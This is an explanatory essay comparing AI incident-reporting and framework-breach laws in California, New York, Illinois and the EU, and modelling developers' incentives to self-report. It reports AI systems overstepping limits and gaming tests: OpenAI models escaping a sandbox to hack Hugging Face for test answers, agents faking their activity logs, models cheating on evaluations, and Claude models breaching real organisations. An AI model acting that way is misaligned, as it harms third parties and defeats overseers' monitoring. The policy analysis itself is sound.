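# Breach reporting and redress duties for AI developers, and whether they work without independent oversight

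## The three duties and the laws that impose them

Breach reporting and redress duties are legal obligations on the companies that build the most capable AI models. These companies must tell a public authority when something has gone seriously wrong, account for failures to follow their own published safety rules, and in some cases correct those failures. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such duties. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and keeps a comparison of these laws, the first obligations took effect in August 2025 in the EU and January 2026 in California. Those in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027.

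The laws apply to companies mainly according to how much computation they use to train their models. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which adjust its weights, the numerical parameters that help determine its outputs. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more operations than a legal threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets that threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

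A *safety framework* is the document in which a developer states how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The California Legislature treats a risk as severe if it could lead to a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have played one of a few roles in the incident, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds that would signal danger, the safeguards required at those thresholds, the use of outside testers, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of the developer's own internal use.

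The legislature did not prescribe how strict a developer's framework should be. It left the content to the company and required the company to comply with what it had written. The major developers had already been publishing frameworks voluntarily, but a large developer that departs from its own framework now breaks the law.

Authorities need reports from developers because outsiders can't observe much of what matters. Customers, researchers and journalists can try a released model and notice when it misbehaves. But a model that is still in training, or that only the company's own staff use, runs under the company's control, and its activity is recorded in the company's logs. If such a model tampers with the software that monitors it, it is employees who find out. To address this, the California Legislature required large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic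 risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Incident reports must also state whether the incident was related to internal use.

Evidence also gets lost over time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI developers, notes that the relevant information is often "dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer notices an incident. An outside investigator who arrives months later may find little of it left.

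### Incidents and framework breaches

A *reportable incident* is an event that the law requires a developer to report. American statutes call this a "critical safety incident" and EU law calls it a "serious incident", each with its own definition. A *framework breach* is a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework, whether or not harm results. Either can occur without the other.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before its staff use any new model widely, outside biologists will test whether the model can help with pathogens. Managers skip the test because the project is running late, and the model luckily turns out to be harmless. The company has broken its promise, but no incident has occurred under any of the laws.

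A developer can keep every promise it has made and still have a reportable incident. Suppose it runs the tests, guards the weights and monitors its models as its framework describes, but a model working on an ordinary internal programming task falsifies the monitoring logs and conceals the change, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The incident is reportable in all three states, but the developer has breached nothing unless its framework guaranteed that monitoring would never fail.

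The two can coincide, as when a company neglects the security it promised and then loses its model weights to a thief who uses them to kill. Anyone assessing whether reporting works must still distinguish them, because outsiders are more likely to learn of some failures than others. Incidents with victims tend to become known because someone is hurt, a utility goes down, or the police start asking questions. A skipped test that harms nobody may leave no evidence outside the company. The *detection probability*, meaning the chance that an unreported breach is discovered some other way, is therefore likely to be low for the failures that would give early warning. It is also likely to be low for many *near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

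### Notification, explanation, restoration

A *notification duty* obliges the developer to tell an authority of an incident or breach within a set time. A few lines can be enough to meet it. An *explanation duty* obliges the developer to say what it breached, why, and what it will do about it. The company that skipped the biologists' test would have to admit the omission, give the late project as the reason, and describe how it will prevent a repeat. A *restoration duty* obliges the developer to return to compliance, usually by a deadline. The company would have to commission the missing test, and perhaps withdraw the model from staff until the results came in.

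*Redress* means notice, repair or compensation for the people harmed by a breach. A developer can return to full compliance without providing any of these. If the untested model had helped someone poison a water supply, running the test afterwards would make the company compliant with its framework again but would not help the people who drank the water.

All of these duties depend on the developer, which knows the most about the failure but also has the most to lose from reporting it. *Independent oversight* means scrutiny by people the developer does not control and cannot silence: journalists, outside researchers, auditors, and regulators able to check for themselves. An office that only files what developers send it does not qualify. The main open question about the new laws is how much the duties achieve without this oversight.

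### The four laws compared

The American statutes closely resemble one another. California's governor approved SB 53 on September 29, 2025. New York's governor signed that state's law in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both repeat California's definitions of a frontier developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost word for word. The Illinois governor signed that state's act, better known as SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies SB 315 as the first state law to mandate independent third-party safety audits.

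Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market, to report serious incidents, among other duties. The Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties and covers incident reporting in its Commitment 9. Signing the Code is voluntary. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, and companies that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

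The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, though the European AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's chapter assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They also warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

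The Illinois penalties in the table come from the engrossed bill, the version that preceded the governor's signature.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act Article 55 and Code, Commitment 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report incidents | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | As in California | As in California | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
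| Who faces the penalty | Only developers with revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California | All providers with these duties |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
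| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | As in California | As in California | No separate deadline in Commitment 9 |
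| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | As in New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the Act |

The deadlines differ more in when they start than in how long they are. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. A California developer in the middle of an internal inquiry might argue that it has discovered only symptoms so far, which is much harder to argue in the other two states.

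Under the European Commission's chapter, the deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, and the duty applies if a causal link is reasonably likely. A developer has two days to report a crippled power grid but ten to report a death, so the deadlines do not follow the severity of the harm. Presumably the drafters gave the shortest deadlines to events that authorities can still contain. The chapter also allows late reports in "exceptional circumstances", which the state deadlines do not.

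California and Illinois chose emergency-management agencies to receive incident reports, while New York chose its financial regulator. A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will implement the law there (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). Large developers must register with it by January 1, 2027, but a spokesperson would not give details of how the state would act against companies that fail to register (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). The Attorney General is responsible for penalties for unreported incidents and breached frameworks, and on November 17, 2026 announced a unit to lead enforcement of the act (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*).

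A federal law could change where the reports go. All three states let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. California's law does not require that standard to include reports to the state, so California could have to rely on the federal government to pass them on. New York's law requires developers to send the state copies at the same time. In Illinois, the federal standard must also include independent audits.

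The American rules require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earns less than $500 million a year must report incidents to the state but faces no civil penalty under these provisions if it fails to. Even for the smallest developer that the California Legislature classed as large, a $1 million penalty is a small sum, less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue, although penalties for several violations would add up. The European ceiling is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, so it grows with the company once turnover exceeds €500 million.

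### Breaches that no developer has to report

None of the three state statutes requires a developer to report a framework breach that caused no incident. The legislatures did make the breach itself punishable, and a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" is liable for the same civil penalty as one that hides an incident. But developers must report to the state only critical safety incidents and summaries of internal-use risk assessments. The company that skipped its biologists' test has therefore broken California law and risks a penalty of up to $1 million, but it has no duty to tell the state.

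A few provisions come close to requiring a developer to disclose that it skipped a test required by its own framework. Under California's law, a large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, so it could not claim to have run the test. It is less clear whether it may stay silent, since a report that leaves out the skipped test could itself mislead. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the assessments it conducted under the framework, and an attentive reader might notice that one is missing, but this helps little while the model is used only internally. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This requires it to explain the change in policy but does not address past violations of the old one.

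The New York State Senate authorised the state's AI office to consider additional reporting requirements, in wording that looks broad enough to cover breaches. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require an outside auditor to describe and explain material deviations. Until then, SB 315 imposes no framework duty that a developer could breach.

The European Commission's chapter comes closest to imposing a duty to explain breaches, since signatories must record in a periodic assessment any failures to follow their frameworks and the reasons for them. But the measure on framework notifications, which gives the AI Office access to the framework and its updates, does not mention the assessment. The Office can ask for evidence of adherence, but it would need some reason to ask.

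Even for incidents, the American reports require little detail. The developer must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. It need not give a cause or a remedy, and amending the report later is optional. A signatory of the European Code must describe the chain of events, the harm and its victims, and its own response in the first report. It must then provide updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolution.

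That last deadline runs from the day the developer resolves the incident, so it doesn't push the developer to resolve it sooner. None of the three state statutes sets a date for returning to compliance with a framework either. The European provisions on framework assessment require remediation plans where there is a risk of future non-adherence, but set no time limit. The closest thing to a running deadline in the American laws is a penalty of $1,000 a day in New York and Illinois for failing to file a registration statement or to correct false information in it. That statement covers ownership, addresses and contact persons, not safety practice. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a New York bill, the "RAISE Act 2.0", that would impose fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones.

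These laws provide almost no redress. The state penalties go to public funds, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right of action, though injured people keep any claims they have under other law. Under the European Commission's chapter, an incident is resolved only once the developer has adopted corrective measures, including measures "to rectify the harm, if possible", but the chapter gives victims no right to demand them.

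| | Notification | Explanation | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Incidents only | No cause or remedy required | Duty to comply with the framework; no deadline |
| New York | Incidents only | No cause or remedy required; the state office may add rules | Duty to comply with the framework; no deadline |
| Illinois | Incidents only | Auditor explains material deviations, from 2028 | Duty to comply with the framework from 2028; no deadline |
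| EU Code | Incidents | Root cause of incidents to the AI Office; reasons for breaches in the developer's own assessment | Remediation plans for risks of future breach; no deadline |

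## Which events must be reported

A developer must report only events that the law defines as incidents, and the developer makes the first judgement about whether an event qualifies. The American states use a shared definition, which *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) criticises as too narrow. The European definition covers more kinds of harm, but it is less clear which models it applies to. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked another company during a test, and lawyers still disagree about whether European law required OpenAI to report the attack.

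### The American definition

The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm.

Under this provision, a developer must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights, the provision would not require the developer to tell California until someone was killed or injured as a result, and by then it might be impossible to show that the stolen copy caused the harm.

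Harm from a catastrophic risk must be reported once the risk has materialised, which Arnold and Llerena take to mean that the casualties or damage must reach the scale of a catastrophe. The model must also have played one of the roles listed in the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. These include unsupervised cyberattacks and unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An attack on a power grid by criminals who supervised the model at every step would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, however many people died. The legislature also excluded harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

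Loss of control must be reported if it causes death or bodily injury to even one person, a far lower threshold than for a catastrophe. But the legislature did not define loss of control, and if a model escapes and causes only computer damage or financial loss, the event doesn't have to be reported unless the damage exceeds $1 billion.

Deception of the developer is the only category that requires no harm. The model must use deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" and outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers build tests to elicit deception, and without this exclusion they might have to report the tests that succeed. The exclusion applies only to deception, so a model that escaped and injured someone during such a test would still cause a reportable incident.

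None of the four categories requires the developer to have released the model, so a model that exists only in the laboratory can cause a reportable incident if it hurts someone or deceives its developer in the required way.

### The European definition

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome, whether the AI leads to it directly or indirectly. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide*, an unofficial summary, lists four such outcomes: a death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Any one of these is enough, so a serious blackout counts even if nobody dies.

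It is harder to say when a violation of rights becomes a serious incident. The Commission has published draft guidance on the definition, but for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, not for frontier models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says the guidance makes a previously abstract term more concrete. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission proposed that interference with fundamental rights should be reportable only if it is significant and on a large scale. One of the Commission's examples is biometric identification that frequently misidentifies people from certain backgrounds.

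For frontier models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the four outcomes in the Act. This matters when a model breaks into a computer system but injures nobody. The table applies both definitions to five invented cases.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A spy copies the weights of a released model, and nobody comes to harm | Not reportable | Probably reportable, as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code |
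| A released model escapes control and kills one person | Reportable | Reportable |
| Criminals closely supervise a released model while using it to black out a city, and nobody dies | Not reportable | Probably reportable, as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| A model falsifies its monitoring logs during ordinary work, and nobody comes to harm | Reportable only if this demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Probably not reportable |
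| A model tries to break into another company and fails | Reportable only if it also deceived its developer in a way that demonstrates such a risk | Probably not reportable |

### The attack on Hugging Face

During an internal test of their hacking ability over a weekend in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. For the test, OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse hacking requests. About 700 agents, meaning copies of the models that pursue a task without step-by-step instructions, joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

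Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, but had physically injured nobody.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This is clearly right for the three categories that require harm, because nobody died or suffered bodily injury and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion.

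It is less obvious whether the last condition, deception, was met. Arnold and Llerena examined the conditions in July and found it uncertain whether each was met. They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, but public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, about two weeks after Snow spoke, outside investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

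The exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and nothing suggests it was trying to elicit deception of its own staff. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion in the statute's text is narrower than that.

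Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition, a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. The attack did limited financial damage, far short of mass casualties, and most capability improvements somewhat increase the possible consequences of a model's actions. But the legislature named unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control as two of the routes to catastrophe, and this attack involved both. The condition also concerns risk, so the absence of large losses does not settle whether it was met. The Office's conclusion is defensible, but the statute does not require it, and the case for reporting became stronger after the hearing. A spokesperson for the Office later defended the narrow reading, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

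The attack also showed that the deception category is circular. To decide whether it must report, a developer has to know whether its model deceived it and what the deception implies about the risk of catastrophe. Often it can learn this only by investigating. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce this information, so it makes little sense for the duty to report to depend on already having it.

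Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover several other events either. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener had nevertheless told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong.

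### Whether EU duties reach an unreleased model

In Europe the dispute is mainly about whether the AI Act applies to a model that its developer has not yet put on the market. Küsters, who works on digital policy at the think tank CEP, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack likely falls outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and the duty to report serious incidents in Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally, so on this reading it had no clear duty to tell the European AI Office anything. Küsters calls the gap structural because developers carry out their most demanding tests before release.

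*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) disagrees about this attack, concluding that it was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be. HSF Kramer was more cautious in July, writing that incidents of this kind could engage Article 55, depending on the consequences, which were still under investigation.

Küsters's argument is strongest for the research prototype. But OpenAI describes only one of the two models as "pre-release", and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, it had reporting duties for that model, and a later test of it would be hard to describe as research before market entry. An attack by the prototype alone would be much easier to place outside the Act.

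Even if the Act applied, someone would have to show that the incident was serious. The attack killed nobody, and a few internal datasets and credentials do not obviously amount to serious damage to property. The most direct way to show this is through the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which OpenAI accepted when it signed. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to models that Article 2(8) exempts.

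Commission officials have not publicly settled the question. At the end of July they said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before going public. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally", and another said the incidents highlighted the importance of monitoring by developers (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In mid-October the EU was investigating both companies, and according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), it was still unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

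OpenAI's conduct does not settle the matter either. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post on a training company's website, says the company filed a report that it may not have been required to file. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, so a cautious company has reason to file when in doubt. Yet a Commission spokesperson confirmed to the news outlet Euractiv that OpenAI had sent no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported.

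### Narrow and wide triggers

Legislators can limit a reporting duty to harm that has already happened, or extend it to near misses and the behaviour of models that nobody outside the company has used. Harm is easier to recognise, and a developer knows that it must report a death. An authority that is told only about deaths and disasters will also receive few reports and can take each one seriously.

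A law that covers only mass casualties and enormous losses gives the government little information it would not already have, as Arnold and Llerena argue. They would require developers to report the theft of a model or the loss of control over one even when nobody is harmed. More generally, they would require reports of whatever is most likely to change the authorities' understanding of risk, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced biological or hacking capabilities, and security failures.

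They also want the laws to give authorities more information about unreleased models. A developer's own staff usually get the most capable models first, and they may run them with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did in July. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to widen as companies use AI to speed up their own research. Küsters points out that aviation faced a similar problem and developed independent accident investigation that covers test flights as well as certified operations.

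The main objection to broad reporting triggers is that they could overwhelm the authority receiving the reports. Arnold and Llerena themselves cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every such attempt were reportable, a warning of real danger could easily get lost among thousands of trivial reports. Küsters describes the same difficulty inside OpenAI, where agents apparently acknowledged in some of their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate. A warning sign that appears across millions of runs is of little use as an alarm, and the company would not solve this by forwarding every instance to a regulator.

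The regulators also have small staffs. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the AI Office had 34 people in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team.

A wide trigger can also discourage testing, because a developer that looks harder for dangerous behaviour will find more of it to report. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge a similar problem when a duty arises only if a company conducts a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to skip them or do them badly. Arnold and Llerena therefore recommend minimum requirements.

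They propose handling the volume of reports by asking for less information about more events. Developers would still have to report the most severe incidents quickly. For many others, including attacks like the one on Hugging Face, a developer could send a brief notice and supply the details after dealing with the problem, or include the event in a periodic report that combines and anonymises several incidents. Large developers already send California regular summaries of their assessments of internal use, and the same channel might work for these reports. Adding a count of near misses and a description of the worst would create little extra work for developers or the state.

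Nobody has yet shown which of these designs works best for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes a literature with different and even conflicting proposals, and no comprehensive analysis of when each design is appropriate. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) include how to sort incident information among the choices California must make early, because it will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

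Another way to limit the burden is to make only some reports compulsory. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed SB 53, favoured mandatory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users. The legislature adopted a similar approach. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, members of the public may report them through the same mechanism, and the law encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models. The Office of Emergency Services must review the developers' mandatory reports but does not have to review those from the public.

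Voluntary reports from outsiders help much less with models under test than with released models, which many people use. Hugging Face had detected the attack and could study the traces, so it was in a better position than most outsiders, but it still could not tell which model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward.

### OpenAI's proposed amendment

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, to keep models from bypassing the company's internal controls.

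SB 53 already covers some incidents involving unreleased models, so the proposal would matter most for the conduct it adds. It would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face without requiring an injury or proof of deception, and the word "could" might bring in failed attempts. It would also settle whether models still in training are covered, since they may not yet have used enough computation to meet the statute's definition of a frontier model. But the proposed category is still narrow. It would exclude a model knocking another company's service offline without exposing confidential information, and a human intruder stealing a model's weights.

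The request attracted attention partly because of OpenAI's record. The company had opposed SB 1047, and The Next Web notes that it did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* is more cautious about the claim that OpenAI fought SB 53. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, the company warned about the cost of fragmented state rules but did not name the bill. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, mocked OpenAI's account of its past support but welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, so it helps to hear it from OpenAI.

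OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and there is no sign that the legislature acted on it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues mention no amendment in the summary of their November 10, 2026 report, and they say California still has to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. The definition of a critical safety incident therefore appears to be the same as in the law Newsom signed in 2025.

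Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These definitions determine who has to report. The department is not required to reconsider which events developers must report, so covering more events would probably require a new bill.

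New York and Illinois enacted their laws before the attack became public, Illinois only ten days before. New York's AI office might still be able to widen the duty without new legislation, because it has the power to consider additional reporting requirements. The EU amended its AI Act in 2026, but negotiators had already reached political agreement on the changes in May. HSF Kramer notes that the changes postponed certain duties for high-risk systems but did not alter the timetable for general-purpose models. Küsters has asked the Commission to clarify, in the Code or in guidance on Article 55, how developers should report serious incidents that arise during pre-release testing.

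## Incentives to self-report, in theory and in other industries

Even when an event clearly meets the legal definition, someone at the company has to decide to report it. Economists have modelled this decision since the early 1990s, mostly for pollution, and other industries have had reporting duties long enough for researchers to measure the results. Much of this work suggests that companies have more reason to report when they think someone else may find out.

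### The reporting decision

Consider a developer that cares only about money and knows that it has had a reportable incident. If it reports, it bears a cost r. This covers staff time and legal fees, but also whatever the report sets off, such as an investigation or a delayed product release. If it stays silent, it pays nothing unless the incident comes to light, which happens with probability p. In that case it pays a fine for its silence, F, and suffers other losses, L, such as lawsuits and departing customers. The expected cost of silence is p(F + L), so the developer reports when

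r < p(F + L).

In other words, reporting pays once p exceeds r/(F + L).

Suppose reporting would cost $20 million and the fine is $1 million, the American maximum for a first violation. If L is zero, staying silent costs at most $1 million even when detection is certain, so it is cheaper than reporting at any p. If L is $200 million, reporting is cheaper once p exceeds 20/201, or about 10 percent. The table varies these invented figures.

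| Case | r ($ million) | F ($ million) | L ($ million) | Reporting pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other losses | 20 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| Large other losses | 20 | 1 | 200 | 10.0% |
| Fine tripled | 20 | 3 | 200 | 9.9% |
| Other losses doubled | 20 | 1 | 400 | 5.0% |
| Cost of reporting halved | 10 | 1 | 200 | 5.0% |
| Very large fine, no other losses | 20 | 600 | 0 | 3.3% |

Tripling a small fine barely changes the incentive to report. Halving the cost of reporting has about the same effect as doubling the losses that follow discovery. The $600 million fine in the last row is the European maximum for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. A fine that large could motivate reporting even if the company expected no lost customers or lawsuits.

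The result depends on what causes the other losses. In the table, the developer loses $200 million only if others discover that it hid the incident. But customers might leave because of the incident itself, whoever revealed it. In that case, if the report becomes public, reporting costs $220 million for certain and silence costs at most $201 million, so silence is cheaper at any p. A developer has much more reason to report if the authority keeps the report confidential, or if the public punishes concealment much more severely than the original failure.

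The detection probability, p, also varies with the type of failure. For a skipped safety test, p might be only 2 percent. In the example with large other losses, the expected cost of hiding the skipped test would then be about $4 million, far below the $20 million cost of reporting it.

### Smaller fines for those who report

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) asked how an authority should set fines when offenders can turn themselves in. In their basic model, an offender who reports pays only a reduced fine set by the authority, while one who stays silent risks an examination and, if caught, the full fine.

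Suppose the full fine for a violation is $1 million and the authority examines one company in ten. A violator's expected fine is then $100,000. The authority announces that any company that reports its own violation will pay $100,000, or slightly less. A company deciding whether to break the rule faces the same expected cost as before, so the offer does not weaken deterrence. But companies that have broken the rule now have no reason to hide it.

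The authority saves money because it doesn't have to examine companies that have already confessed. If 200 out of 1,000 companies break the rule and report it, an authority that examines a tenth of the rest carries out 80 examinations rather than 100. Companies that dislike risk also gain, because they pay a small, certain penalty instead of risking a large one.

When detection is unlikely, only a very large discount gives people a financial reason to self-report. At a detection probability of 10 percent, the fine for those who self-report can be no more than a tenth of the full fine, and at 2 percent no more than a fiftieth. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real authorities often offered discounts too small to persuade people to come forward.

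The scheme still depends on examinations. If the authority stops examining companies that stay silent, p falls to zero, and so does the largest fine that anyone would volunteer to pay. In a version of the model with offences of different severity, Kaplow and Shavell found that the authority should most often examine those who claim to have done nothing wrong and should not examine those who admit the worst offence. An AI regulator following this advice would direct most of its checks at developers that report no breaches. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify". On this theory, the trust is reasonable only if the state has a real chance of catching a developer that hides something.

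The AI laws in American states mainly penalize failure to report, with little reward for self-reporting. A large developer that has breached its safety framework faces the same maximum penalty whether it admits the breach or the state discovers it. An attorney general might seek a smaller penalty from a company that came forward, but the company can't count on that when deciding whether to report. If a breach had a 10 percent chance of discovery and carried a $1 million penalty, Kaplow and Shavell's rule would cap the penalty for admitting it at $100,000.

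### Companies that do not look

Kaplow and Shavell's basic model assumes that offenders know what they have done, though they acknowledge that a firm may not realise, for instance, that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, studied firms that must search for their own violations. They argue that such firms will search too little, because searching creates documents and informed employees that make it easier for the regulator to find violations the firm leaves uncorrected.

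Suppose a factory suspects that it is causing $3 million of environmental harm, which would cost $2 million to clean up. The regulator has a 30 percent chance of discovering the harm if the factory has investigated it and a 15 percent chance if it hasn't. The regulator sets the fine at $10 million, so that a factory that investigates and leaves the harm in place expects to pay $3 million, the full amount of the harm. A factory that has investigated will therefore clean up, for $2 million. But a factory that never investigates expects to pay only 15 percent of $10 million, or $1.5 million, so it does better by staying ignorant, even if investigating is free. Society then loses the $1 million that a clean-up would have saved.

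If the clean-up cost $4 million, an investigation would bring the factory no benefit. It would still choose not to clean up, and its expected fine would double from $1.5 million to $3 million.

During a costly environmental review of its plant in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state's health department then sought more than $1 million in fines, based on what Coors had disclosed. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the department would never have known about the emissions without the company's own investigation.

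Pfaff and Sanchirico's ideal remedy is a higher fine for firms that didn't look for violations. In the example, a $20 million fine for an uninvestigated violation would make the expected cost $3 million either way, and the factory would no longer gain from ignorance. But a regulator usually can't tell whether a firm has looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose fining a firm more for harms it would have chosen to fix had it known about them. This punishes ignorance, whereas ordinary criminal enforcement is harsher on firms that knew.

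AI developers face the same problem, because much of the evidence sits in test logs that perhaps nobody has read closely. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own past hacking tests for runs in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April.

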